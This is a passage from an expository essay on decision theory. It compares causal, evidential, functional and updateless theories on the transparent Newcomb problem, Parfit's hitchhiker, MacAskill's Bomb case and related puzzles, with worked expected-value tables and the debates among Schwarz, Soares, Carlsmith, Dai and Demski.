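| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

All three updateless theories recommend one box when the boxes are visible, and all three updateful theories recommend both. The counterfactual mugging divides them in the same way, because an agent who takes the tails result into account sees only a loss of $100. An FDT agent therefore pays Omega because it is updateless, not because it considers logical dependence. An updateless causal theorist pays too, since having a different rule before the toss would have caused Omega to make a different prediction. In the twin dilemma,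 the players observe nothing before they choose, so updatelessness makes no difference and the updateless causal theorist still defects.

An agent who compares rules will still refuse to pay Omega if she first updates on the coin landing tails, because every rule that pays then looks $100 worse than one that refuses. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues prefer the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

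Updateless EDT is a serious rival to FDT because it agrees with FDT in every column of the table and avoids the problem of discovering logical dependence. MacDermott and colleagues find that the two theories seem to diverge only in problems that philosophers consider questionable, such as the smoking lesion. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Someone who cares mainly about the verdicts in the table can therefore get them without logical counterfactuals. An FDT supporter has to argue that the smoking lesion, or a problem like it, shows a real difference between the theories.

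MacDermott and colleagues knew of no earlier published version of updateful FDT. Its verdicts match EDT's in all three columns, but the researchers expect the two theories to differ on XOR blackmail, in which a letter demanding money is evidence of a disaster that paying would not prevent.

### When the agent can work out the prediction

The agent can learn by calculating as well as by observing the world, and this causes trouble in a variant of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. The predictor has little computing power. It reasons about the agent's design without running her whole program, and fills box B if it concludes that she will take one box. The agent knows the predictor's program and has time to finish running it before she chooses.

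Suppose the agent simulates the predictor and treats the result as settled. She then knows whether box B is full, and either way she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The predictor can deduce by a short argument that she will take both, without knowing how her simulation will end, so it leaves box B empty and she gets $1,000. A less powerful agent that couldn't simulate the predictor could have taken only box B and received the million.

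The policy version of UDT doesn't automatically solve her problem. Its policies assign acts to observations, and the predictor's output is a mathematical fact that she can work out without observing anything new. If she works it out before she evaluates her policies, she assumes the box is already empty when she evaluates one-boxing, and so assigns it a value of $0. An agent that searches for proofs has the same problem if it can prove what the predictor will output before it considers its own acts.

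The agent would do better to choose a policy for responding to the results of her calculations, and to judge that policy by the beliefs she held before she calculated anything. One policy is to take one box whatever the simulation shows. If the predictor can recognize from her design that she follows this policy, the box is full and the policy is worth $1,000,000. If her policy is instead to run the simulation and then take whatever looks best, it is worth $1,000. Refusing to update on mathematical results is called logical updatelessness.

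She can't refuse to update on all of mathematics, however, because she would then have no basis for preferring one policy to another. She needs arithmetic to add up her winnings, and she needs to reason about the predictor's program to discover that a one-boxing policy leads to a full box. She could treat a result as settled unless it depends on her own policy, but she would then need to know which mathematical facts would be different if her policy were different, which is the unsolved problem of logical counterfactuals.

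Even facts that clearly don't depend on her can cause difficulty. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi, asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and rewards predicted payers if it is even. Before she calculates the digit, paying looks worth $4,950. If she then finds that it is odd, she learns that it could never have been even. To pay, she must keep giving equal weight to a case she knows is mathematically impossible. If Omega had asked instead about the number 7, which she has known to be odd since childhood, hardly anyone would advise her to pay. There is no agreed rule for how much mathematics her starting beliefs should include. If she includes too much, she loses the million in Agent Simulates Predictor, and if she includes too little, she may commit to a policy that a minute's thought would have shown to be foolish.

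Choosing a policy is harder when other agents are involved. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who commits first to going straight does well if the other notices and swerves. Each therefore has a reason to commit before working out what the other will do, but if both commit, they crash. Dai calls this a commitment race and says that it extends into "logical time", the order in which agents work things out, which may differ from the order of events on a clock. An agent who declines to update on what she calculates about her opponent may gain the advantage of committing first, or may crash into an opponent who did the same. Abram Demski and a colleague have tried to build logically updateless agents from logical inductors, which are simulated betting markets for mathematical statements. They report running into both commitment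 races and the difficulty of defining logical counterfactuals.

### Dai's later doubts

Dai became less confident in UDT. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he writes that he is unsure whether UDT "is even on the right track". He suggests that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute may have been wrong to present FDT, which he regards as its variant of UDT, as a clear advance. He thinks more philosophers might have been interested if the institute had said that this line of thought had uncovered a whole set of new problems. He lists seven, including logical counterfactuals and commitment races, and says that as far as he knows none has a definitive solution. Some researchers are more hopeful. One who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents replied that progress on that theory had strengthened the case for the intuition behind UDT, even though early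 attempts to formalize the intuition had failed.

One item on the list, which Dai calls indexical values, bears directly on the counterfactual mugging. People care about what happens to themselves, here and now, as well as about the world as a whole. UDT's utility function takes entire histories of the world as its input, so it cannot express such values. An agent who cares equally about every way the coin might have landed has good reason to give up $100, but a person who cares especially about the self who has seen tails may have good reason to keep it. Dai leaves this conflict unresolved, but it suggests that UDT could suit a machine whose designers choose its values, and that its advice to humans is doubtful.

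Dai also asks how people, who can't read their own source code, could work out how their decisions correlate with those of other agents. He questions UDT's treatment of anthropic reasoning too, which concerns what an observer should believe about which of several observers she is. Under UDT, the rival approaches to anthropic reasoning are different preferences, and Dai asks whether that is right and where the preferences would come from.

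He also raises a problem about mixed populations. Suppose 90% of people follow a logical theory and 10% follow CDT, nobody can tell who is who, and a stranger pairs them at random for a single prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the twin case. The logical agents cooperate, because if they all defected they would get only $1,000 each. They average $900,000. The causal agents defect and average $901,000, so none of them has a reason to convert. One reply is that the causal agents profit from their position, like someone who can cheat while everybody else believes cheating is impossible, and that their higher average is little evidence about who reasons better. Dai isn't satisfied, because the logical agents don't get the same advantage when they are the minority. If only 10% follow a logical theory, they average $100,000 by cooperating, and the causal agents average $101,000.

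## The version in which both boxes are visible

In the counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent must decide whether to give up $100 that she knows she will never get back. She faces a similar choice in a variant of Newcomb's problem, where she must decide whether to leave $1,000 behind when she can already see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares take this variant from Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* and call it the transparent Newcomb problem.

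Both boxes are now transparent. Box A holds $1,000. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only box B on seeing that B was full. She looks at the contents of both boxes and then chooses.

### What the predictor has to predict

In the standard problem, the predictor only has to work out which act the agent will perform. Here her act may depend on what she sees, which is why Drescher's rule mentions a full box. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* explains why the predictor can't simply fill box B if it expects one-boxing and leave it empty otherwise. An agent might take both boxes if B is full and only B if it is empty. If the predictor fills B, she will take both boxes, so it should have left B empty. If it leaves B empty, she will take only B, so it should have filled it. No predictor could follow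 the rule for this agent.

An agent with the opposite habit, who takes one box if B is full and both if it is empty, would make either prediction come true, so the rule would not determine what the predictor should do. Drescher's rule avoids both difficulties because it depends on what the agent would do on seeing a full box, which is the same whatever the box actually holds.

The predictor can therefore make a mistake that nobody discovers, by leaving box B empty for someone who would have taken one box on seeing it full. Arbital describes hypothetical players who are indignant at finding the box empty. Most of them are probably wrong to think they would have taken one box if it had been full. Suppose that a hundred players would take one box on seeing B full and a hundred would take both. A predictor that is right 99% of the time leaves the box empty for one player in the first group and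 99 in the second, so if all 100 complained, one complaint would be justified.

The small error rate is also deliberate. If the predictor could never be wrong, a full box B would rule out taking both boxes, and a follower of EDT who considered taking both would have to condition on an event with probability zero. With an error rate of 1%, taking both boxes when B is full is rare but possible.

### Why Carl and Eve both take two

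Carl, who follows CDT, reasons as he did in the standard problem. He cannot cause box B to be full or empty. If he sees a million dollars in it, he gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only box B.

Eve, who follows EDT, took one box in the standard problem because doing so was evidence that box B was full. Now she can see what is in it, so her choice gives her no further evidence. If she sees that the box is full and imagines learning that she takes both, she concludes that the predictor has made one of its rare mistakes, not that the box is really empty. Her figures are therefore the same as Carl's, and she takes both too. If box B is empty, each of them takes both boxes for the $1,000.

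The predictor can foresee this, so it usually leaves box B empty for them, and they average $11,000. Eve would have done better if somebody had covered box B before she looked inside.

Arbital considers the problem important because many people think of EDT as the theory for anyone who accepts the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. Yet Eve ends up as poor as Carl here. If a richer player asks her why, she can only give the two-boxers' answer that the predictor has penalized rational behaviour.

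### The four policies

Fiona, who follows FDT, has a graph with two nodes for her decision function, one for its output when she sees that box B is full and one for when she sees that it is empty. The prediction depends only on her output for a full box, and it determines what is in box B and therefore which of the two outputs she acts on.

When Carl and Eve see the million, they discard every scenario in which box B is empty. Fiona keeps those scenarios. She uses what she sees to select the node she will set, which in this case is the one for a full box. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes on seeing B empty. Her two hypotheticals are then worth:

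- One box on seeing B full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + q × $10.
- Both boxes on seeing B full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + q × $990.

(Where this has $10,010, Yudkowsky and Soares print "$110,00", which is a misprint.) Taking one box is better whatever q is. Setting q to 1 or 0 gives the value of each complete policy:

| On seeing B full | On seeing B empty | Average winnings |
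|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | $990,010 |
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $10,010 |

Under the best policy, Fiona takes only the million dollars and leaves the $1,000, even though she can see both and nobody will take the million away. She does this because the predictor filled the box based on what her function outputs in this situation. When she supposes that her function outputs "both boxes", she must also suppose that the box she sees would probably be empty.

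On the same policy, she takes both boxes if she sees that B is empty, which happens only when the predictor has misjudged her. The predictor did not consider what she would do in that case, so her choice there has no effect on the prediction, and leaving box A behind would cost her $1,000. An agent who took one box whatever she saw would average $10 less than Fiona. The difference is small only because the predictor seldom leaves box B empty for either of them.

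The advice for Fiona when box B is empty depends on Drescher's wording of the predictor's rule. Schwarz's rule doesn't mention what the agent sees, so the policy that is best for her under Drescher's rule would make either prediction come true. If the predictor left box B empty in such cases, she would do better with a policy of taking one box whatever she saw, which she would have to follow even when box B was empty. Schwarz discusses an agent in that position and takes Yudkowsky and Soares to be saying that she should take only the empty box. They are not committed to this under Drescher's rule.

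The table also leaves out policies that depend on something other than the boxes. Arbital describes an agent who has until the evening to choose. She resolves that if B is full, she will take one box only if the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, ends the day higher. If she then sees that B is full, she can infer that the index will probably rise and buy options that pay out if it does. She might make far more than a million dollars. This works only if the predictor can forecast the stock market as well as it forecasts her. The usual version of the problem does not assume that, so the four policies are enough for it.

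### An agent who updates first

Fiona's calculation gives weight to scenarios in which box B is empty, although she can see that it is full. It might therefore seem that only an updateless agent would leave the $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues conclude this because their updateful version of FDT takes both boxes. Their agent supposes that her function has a certain output, then considers only the scenarios in which box B holds the million, so taking both boxes always gets her $1,000 more.

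Arbital describes a version of TDT in which the agent updates on what she sees and still takes one box. She first revises her beliefs to include the full box, then supposes that her algorithm has a different output and recalculates everything that depends on it, including the contents of box B. In the scenario where her algorithm outputs "both boxes", box B is empty, even though she began by seeing it full.

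This works only if she was not already nearly certain that she would take both boxes on seeing B full. Suppose that before she looked, she thought she was equally likely to take one box or both in that case. When she sees that B is full, she remains 99% confident that the predictor predicted her correctly. If she would take both boxes on seeing B empty, she values "one box" at $990,010 and "both boxes" at $11,000, as Fiona does. If she had instead thought there was less than about a 1% chance that she would take one box, the full box would be a sign that the predictor had probably made a mistake, and the same calculation would favour taking both. Fiona's answer does not depend on how likely she thought she was to take one box.

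Arbital also warns that this version of TDT gets the highest score here but not in general. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent would refuse to pay, because she has seen how the coin landed and her output doesn't affect it.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Many people who would take both boxes in the transparent problem give a different answer when the same choice comes in another form. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. She reaches the city and has to decide whether to pay.

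Carl sees nothing to gain by paying, since he is already safe. Eve also refuses, because once she is in the city, learning that she was $1,000 poorer would be bad news. Both know in the desert that they would not pay, so neither can honestly promise to, and the driver usually leaves them there. Fiona would pay, so the driver usually takes her to the city and she lives.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that this is precisely the transparent Newcomb problem. The driver rescues the agent if she predicts that the agent will pay $1,000 once in the city, and the predictor fills box B if it predicts that the agent will give up $1,000 on seeing it full. The expected values in the two problems differ only by a constant. A policy of paying is worth 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000. Adding $1,001,000 to each gives $990,010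 and $11,000, the values of taking one box and both boxes on seeing B full, for an agent who takes both if it is empty. The policies of taking one box on seeing B empty have no counterpart, because an agent the driver leaves behind has no choice to make.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest that the most vivid image is the money in the second box in Newcomb's problem, and death in the desert in the hitchhiker's. The hitchhiker also has a moral reason to pay, since refusing would betray someone who had saved her life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to presentation are poor guides.

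That counts against relying on the intuition about the hitchhiker as well as the one about the boxes. The moral difference may be a good reason to treat the stories differently. Someone who cares about keeping her word has something to lose by cheating the driver, but nobody has promised the predictor anything. Schwarz makes a similar point about blackmail and the twin dilemma, where he would give a CDT agent pride or concern for others instead of a new decision theory. If that concern were worth more than $1,000 to her, such an agent would pay the driver but, as he says, still take both boxes. A test of whether people accept Fiona's reasoning would have to ask them about a hitchhiker who feels no gratitude and has no scruples about lying.

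### Bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case called Bomb, in which an agent who follows this kind of advice dies. You face two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a bomb, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you, planning to put a bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she had predicted you would take Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

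Followers of CDT and EDT take Right. According to MacAskill, a follower of FDT takes Left, knowing that she will burn. If her algorithm output "Left", it would also have output "Left" in the simulation, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100.

Judged as a policy, taking Left is better unless the agent values her life at more than $10²⁶. It kills her once in 10²⁴ cases, whereas taking Right costs her $100 practically every time.

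MacAskill thinks this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain of the state of the world and of what each act will bring her, she should choose the act that brings her the most. He argues that expected utility is a way of coping with uncertainty, and here there is none. Some people hold that a rational agent is never completely certain of anything about the world. He replies that she can be certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that a slightly weaker principle would cover an agent who was almost certain.

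Fiona seems to violate the same principle when she takes $1,000,000 though she could take $1,001,000. But her choice is easier to defend than that of the person who sees the bomb and takes Left. Nearly everyone with Fiona's policy sees a full box and goes home with a million dollars, so she gives up $1,000 in the same situation in which the policy benefits her. Nearly everyone with a policy of taking Left sees no bomb and saves $100, but the person who does see it burns and gets no benefit from the policy. In that respect Bomb is closer to the counterfactual mugging, although the possible loss is much larger and the possible gain much smaller.

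In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Dai points out that the case doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. If she saw no bomb in Left, she would have taken Left for free, and the predictor would have left the bomb out. A real person who then finds a bomb must be in the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor erred. Her response to seeing a bomb had no influence on the prediction, so under UDT she should take Right. The difficulty arises only if the simulated person also saw a bomb. This is why Drescher's rule has to specify an observation. But if MacAskill's case specifies that the simulated person saw a bomb, his objection still applies in full.

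Abram Demski accepts the verdict for that version. He says that FDT rejects Guaranteed Payoffs in its general form and maximizes expected utility using the probabilities that define the problem, including the predictor's failure rate. He compares the objection to the complaint of a gambler who calls his strategy unwise because he lost, though the odds in his favour were a trillion trillion to one. He also argues that nobody should pose a decision problem without some way of reliably putting agents into it. If the problem began with the bomb already in place and no predictor in its history, it would be a different problem, and Demski's agent would take Right.

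Unlike a gambler who has lost, the person looking at the bomb still has a decision to make, and she can save her life for $100. The comparison with the gambler leaves out this choice, which is what makes Bomb so uncomfortable. If a casino let customers withdraw their bets after the dice had landed, the losers would withdraw. Demski could correctly answer that a predictor who foresees withdrawals will offer worse bets, which is why it is better to be someone who never withdraws. But MacAskill is asking what the person should do now that the bet has gone wrong.

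He also doubts that an agent should judge her acts by her earlier beliefs. Suppose you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but have since found that you prefer hummus. He says that if you judge by your earlier beliefs, you should choose avocado. Demski replies that an updateless agent evaluates what to do in response to each thing she might learn. Judged by her earlier beliefs, it is better to choose hummus if she discovers that she likes it than to choose avocado regardless. So she doesn't ignore what she has learned about sandwiches, just as Fiona doesn't ignore an empty box. Because the sandwich case has no predictor, she makes the same choice as an agent who updates.

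### The charge of insanity

Schwarz calls FDT's recommendations in the transparent problem and in a blackmail case "insane". In the blackmail case, someone who is extremely good at predicting how people react threatens to reveal something that would ruin you unless you pay her $1. You are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. A follower of FDT refuses, because the blackmailer would probably not have approached someone who would refuse. Schwarz asks how this can be relevant when she has already approached you and your only options are to pay or be ruined.

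He makes the same complaint about the boxes, saying that anyone who sees a million dollars in front of her gets $1,000 more by following CDT. He adds that she also does better with CDT if she sees nothing there, though under Drescher's rule Carl and Fiona both take the $1,000 in that case.

Schwarz also has a more technical objection. Decision theorists normally evaluate an act by asking what would happen if the agent performed it. When Fiona evaluates taking both boxes on seeing B full, she gives 99% of the weight to scenarios in which she sees B empty, and so never takes both boxes with B full. She is evaluating an output of her function, which usually has its effect without her acting on it. Yudkowsky and Soares say openly that their theory works this way, but it means that FDT differs from CDT in more than its account of what an act would lead to.

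Schwarz doesn't claim that the charge of insanity refutes anyone. He thinks it insane to refuse the blackmailer, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it irrational to pay her, and Schwarz says that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, isn't persuaded that the objection is decisive either. He suspects that attractive versions of EDT, and perhaps of CDT, would have to require agents to follow the policy they would have wanted to commit to before learning some of what they now know. Such an agent sometimes chooses an option that she knows for certain will pay her less. Carlsmith can accept that, and is more troubled by the lack of a clear answer to how much she should pretend not to know.

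A reader asked Carlsmith whether a hitchhiker who had committed herself to paying while in the desert would violate Guaranteed Payoffs, since she would have no decision left to make in the city. Carlsmith agreed that she would not, if the commitment literally removed the choice. But people usually think of keeping a promise as a choice, and a hitchhiker who pays without having made any commitment can't use this defence.

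### Whether she could have had the extra money

Soares denies that logical decision theorists pass up guaranteed payoffs. A critic says that the hitchhiker who pays could have stayed in the city and kept her $1,000. Soares answers that if the driver read her correctly, this was never a possible outcome, just as an agent with a perfect twin can't defect while the twin cooperates. She can either pay and live or refuse and die in the desert, and she picks the better of the two. He thinks critics can fairly object to how she constructs her hypotheticals, by arguing that nobody standing at a cash machine should imagine that refusing to pay would put her back in the desert. But he considers it a mistake to describe this as an objection to her knowingly taking less money.

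He compares her situation to being told that you may have a cookie or a bonk on the head, and that you are going to choose the bonk. Reaching for the cookie would contradict the description of the problem, which doesn't specify what happens then. The hitchhiker's story does specify it. If someone would not pay, the driver leaves them to die, so an agent who considers not paying should imagine dying, even though she remembers the drive to the city.

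This reply is most natural if the predictor is perfect, and critics object that real predictors are not. Soares answers them with an argument by cases:

1. Either the driver reasoned correctly about the agent, or she did not.
2. If she did not, everyone agrees that the agent should keep the money.
3. If she did, being in the city without paying is impossible, and the agent should pay.
4. CDT, EDT and LDT all combine separate cases in the same way, by weighting them according to their probabilities. Anyone who disagrees with LDT about an imperfect predictor must therefore also disagree about a perfect one.

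Soares calls this a theorem, but says he has only jotted down something that looks like a proof and has not had it checked by a machine. He adds that it would be strange if an agent's behaviour changed completely when a prediction went from certain to overwhelmingly probable.

Carlsmith asked Soares whether "correct" was the right word in the first step, since a driver who tossed a coin might happen to be correct, and nobody should pay her for that. The relevant condition is that her prediction would have been different if the agent had been going to choose differently. Soares agreed, but said that this doesn't change the calculation. If the driver reasons properly 95% of the time and is otherwise as likely to be right as wrong, an agent can treat her as right 97.5% of the time.

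Carlsmith also asked a more damaging question, whether someone could accept the division into cases and still refuse to pay. She is already at the cash machine, alive. If she doesn't pay, she is in the case where the driver misread her, and everyone agrees that she should not pay in that case. Soares conceded that this position is consistent, and that it is held by agents who, like Eve, take one box in the standard problem and both in the transparent one. He objected that such an agent expects to die if she is ever stranded in a desert again, and would pay to become someone who pays. He also thought she wrongly imagined that she controlled the driver's accuracy.

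Carl and Eve do not need to believe that they can make anyone reason better or worse. If a friend guesses that you will put a coin down heads up, and you put it down tails up, you make her guess wrong without affecting what she guessed. Similarly, once box B is visibly full, the predictor will turn out to have been right if Carl takes one box and wrong if he takes both. The probability Carl assigns to "right" therefore depends on which act he supposes, whereas Fiona assigns it 99% whichever output she supposes. Carl and Eve agree with Fiona about how to average over cases, but they reject the assumption in the argument's fourth step that an agent who can see the box may hold the predictor's accuracy fixed while she varies her choice.

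Carlsmith said that he was still confused about this. It reminded him of the smoking lesion problem and the question of whether a smoker can control how common the lesion is. He also imagined a defender of guaranteed payoffs answering that Soares had made matters worse. On the defender's view, it is strange to call taking less money rational, but it is false to say that the hitchhiker would be in the desert if she refused to pay. Soares replied that CDT makes the false claim, because it treats a contradiction as possible. Their disagreement is the familiar one about which counterfactuals should guide a choice, and neither has an argument that the other side would have to accept.

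### Whether she might be the simulation

Neal argues that a causal theorist should take one box if she may be the predictor's simulation, and this argument can be extended to visible boxes. Suppose the predictor shows a simulated agent a full box B and fills the real box B if the simulated agent takes only B.

Let s be Carl's probability that he is the simulation. Suppose that he wants the real Carl to be rich, and that the real Carl takes one box when box B is full and both when it is empty. If Carl is simulated, taking only box B causes the predictor to fill the real Carl's box, which leaves the real Carl $999,000 better off. If he is real, taking one box costs him $1,000. He should therefore take one box if s is above 0.1%. There is always a simulated Carl looking at a full box, and at most one real Carl doing so. If he gives each the same chance of being him, s is at least one half, so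 he takes one box. If he sees an empty box, he knows that he is real, because the predictor never shows the simulation an empty one, and he takes both. CDT now leads to the best of the four policies.

As in the standard problem, the argument does not cover a predictor such as Omicron, who creates no conscious copy of the agent. One could reply that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must itself be conscious. A critic could also stipulate that the simulation is not conscious and that Carl knows he is. But if Carl's knowledge that he is conscious affects what he does, a simulation without it will be a poor guide to his choice. Even so, a predictor can work out that a follower of CDT takes both boxes without simulating his experience of looking at them.

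Carl also has to care what happens to the real Carl. Dai considers a person who cares only about herself, here and now, and who finds the bomb in MacAskill's case. If she is simulated, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will kill her, so she should take Right. UDT can't yield this answer because it can't express such indexical values. Another commenter objected that she would have bound herself to take Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but said he didn't know how to answer someone who pointed out that she had not in fact bound herself.

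In Bomb, a causal theorist who thinks she may be a simulation can still take Right, even if she cares equally about her copies. If she expects to take Right, the simulated person and the real one will both see a bomb, so she has an even chance of being either. Taking Left would save the real person $100 if she is simulated and kill her if she is real, so she takes Right and pays the $100. If she instead expects to take Left, a real person will see a bomb only once in a trillion trillion cases. She can then be almost certain that she is the simulation, and taking Left looks safe. Either expectation therefore gives her reason to act as she expected. In the transparent Newcomb problem, by contrast, an even chance of being simulated is more than enough to justify taking one box, whatever she expected to do.

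## When logical decision theories take both boxes

In the transparent problem, Fiona leaves behind $1,000 that she can see because the predictor worked out what she would do on seeing box B full. If the predictor had predicted some other choice of hers, or if nobody had predicted anything, she would apply the same formula to a different graph and take both boxes, as Carl does.

### Two senses of "already fixed"

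Causal theorists say that the contents of box B are already fixed when the agent chooses. This can mean that somebody filled the box or left it empty earlier, or that the contents do not depend on the present decision. Carl doesn't need to separate the two meanings, because he holds fixed whatever he can't cause, including everything in the past. Fiona does, because she cares only about dependence.

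| | The contents depend on her decision function | The contents do not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Before she chooses | A predictor models this choice and fills B if she will take only B. Fiona takes one box and Carl takes both. | Somebody tosses a coin and fills B on heads. Fiona and Carl take both. |
| After she chooses | Somebody watches her and fills B if she took only B. Fiona and Carl take one. | Somebody tosses a coin and fills B on heads. Fiona and Carl take both. |

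No one chooses differently if the coin is tossed tomorrow instead of yesterday. Carl does choose differently if the predictor makes its prediction and fills the boxes tomorrow instead, but Fiona doesn't.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that an FDT agent varies "all and only" the things that subjunctively depend on her function's output. She takes one box in the standard problem because the contents of the opaque box depend on that output. She takes both boxes when the contents don't depend on it, even if somebody once made a prediction about her.

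An AI that follows CDT and can rewrite itself would turn into what people online call Son-of-CDT. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay explains that such an agent takes one box only if Omega based its prediction on the agent after the rewriting. If Omega made its prediction earlier, the agent takes both boxes, even if Omega could foresee the result of the rewriting. This is because the original agent rewrote itself for the effects, and the rewriting can affect only later predictions. Fiona would take one box in both cases.

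To find out whether box B depends on her present decision, Fiona asks which function the predictor evaluated, and on which input. Her graph has a separate node for each thing she might observe, so her function's output when box B is closed can differ from its output when she can see a million in it. She sets the node for the situation she is in and follows the arrows from there. They lead to box B if the predictor evaluated her function on this input, but not if it used some other input, modelled somebody who reasons differently, or evaluated no function at all.

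*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a post on LessWrong, describes a problem called Discrimination, in which Omega leaves box B empty if it detects that the agent runs TDT and otherwise puts a million dollars in it. Omega checks which theory the agent runs without evaluating her decision function to predict her choice. A TDT agent who imagines that function giving a different output is still imagining an agent who runs TDT, so box B is empty whether she imagines taking one box or both. She therefore takes both to get the $1,000.

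### A prediction about a different choice

Suppose the predictor modelled Fiona in the standard problem, with box B closed, and filled the box if she would take only B there. It then offers her a different problem, in which it opens both boxes, explains what it did, and invites her to take either box B or both. A commenter on the online post *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* proposes nearly the same case and says an FDT agent would obviously take both.

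Two of Fiona's outputs affect her winnings. Her output for the closed box determines whether B is 99% or 1% likely to be full. Her output for the open boxes determines whether she also collects the $1,000 in box A.

| With B closed (the choice the predictor modelled) | With both boxes open (the choice she now makes) | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | $991,000 |
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
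| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $10,000 |

Fiona now sets the node for open boxes. No arrow leads from it to the prediction, so box B is equally likely to be full whether she takes one box or both, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. If she updated on the million she can see, she would compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and still take both. The dominance argument she rejected in Newcomb's problem is sound here because she can hold the contents of box B fixed.

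She would still take one box in the standard problem, where the predictor evaluates the output she is choosing. Taking one box there and both here, the policy in the top row of the table, earns more than any other policy.

Whether Fiona takes both boxes depends on which of her choices the predictor modelled, not on whether she can see the million. Suppose the predictor closes box B again and tells her that its prediction was still about the standard problem. She can no longer see the money, but she still takes both boxes, because doing so is worth $991,000 and taking only B is worth $990,000. In Drescher's transparent problem, by contrast, she can see the million and takes only B. She did take both boxes under Drescher's rule when she saw that B was empty, because the predictor had not modelled her response to an empty box.

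The lid does matter to Eve, who follows EDT. With the boxes open, she takes both, as in the transparent problem. When box B is closed and she is unsure what she would do in the standard problem, taking both boxes may be evidence that she would also take both there, and therefore that box B is empty. She takes only box B if taking both would lower her probability that it is full by more than 0.1 percentage points. Fiona ignores this evidence, as she ignored the evidence about her arteries in the smoking lesion problem.

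Neal's argument that a causal theorist might be the predictor's simulation does not apply when the boxes are open either. The predictor simulated somebody looking at a closed box, so Carl, who can see into box B, knows that he is not the simulation and has no reason to leave the $1,000 for the sake of a real Carl elsewhere.

### Coins and coincidences

If somebody tossed a fair coin and filled box B only on heads, taking only B is worth $500,000 on average and taking both is worth $501,000. Fiona takes both, as do Carl and Eve. The boxes may look to her exactly as they do in Newcomb's problem, with B closed and its contents settled the day before. But nobody evaluated her function to decide whether to fill B, so her graph has no arrow from her output to the box.

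The problem is harder when a random result coincides with something that does depend on the agent, as in Yudkowsky's "Ultimate Newcomb's Problem", which *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* analyses. The small box holds $1,000. The big box is transparent and contains a number that she has no time to test for primality. Omega pays her $1,000,000 if this number is prime, and it chose a prime if and only if it predicted that she would take only the big box. A separate lottery draws a random number each day and pays her $2,000,000 if that number is composite (not prime). Today the lottery happened to draw the number in the big box.

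Carl takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. Eve takes both because doing so is evidence that the number in the box is composite, which today would mean she had won the lottery. Fiona takes only the big box. When she imagines deciding differently, she imagines Omega choosing a different number while the lottery's number stays the same, so the two numbers no longer match. One commenter reasons that if the number in the box is composite, the lottery's number must be too. Soares answers that the numbers match only by coincidence today, and that they would not match if she decided differently.

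Average winnings support him. Let c be the probability that the lottery draws a composite number, and assume that Omega makes its number match whenever it can do so without breaking its own rule. The averages are then:

- Fiona: $1,000,000 + c × $2,000,000.
- Carl: $1,000 + c × $2,000,000.
- Eve: c × $2,001,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000,000.

Eve's formula has two parts because she takes only the big box on days when the numbers differ. If c is 90%, Fiona averages $2,800,000, Eve $1,900,900 and Carl $1,801,000. Other commenters object that the problem statement omits how often Omega arranges a match, and one describes a policy for Omega under which Eve never sees matching numbers and does as well as Fiona. Soares accepts the omission, but he expects the ranking to stay the same except for occasional ties.

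Fiona takes one box here and both boxes when a coin alone decides. In both cases, she assumes that the random result, whether the lottery's number or the coin flip, would be the same whatever her own output was.

### Inverse Newcomb

The online post with the commenter's example is mainly about what its author calls the Inverse Newcomb's Problem. This is the standard problem, with box B closed, except that the predictor fills B if and only if it expects the agent to take both boxes *in the standard problem*. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes the same case with a demon as the predictor and calls it Newcomb's Revenge.

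Fiona would take one box in the standard problem, so box B has a 1% chance of being full. She expects $10,000 from taking only B and $11,000 from taking both, so she takes both. Carl would take both boxes in the standard problem, so his box B has a 99% chance of being full. He also takes both and expects $991,000.

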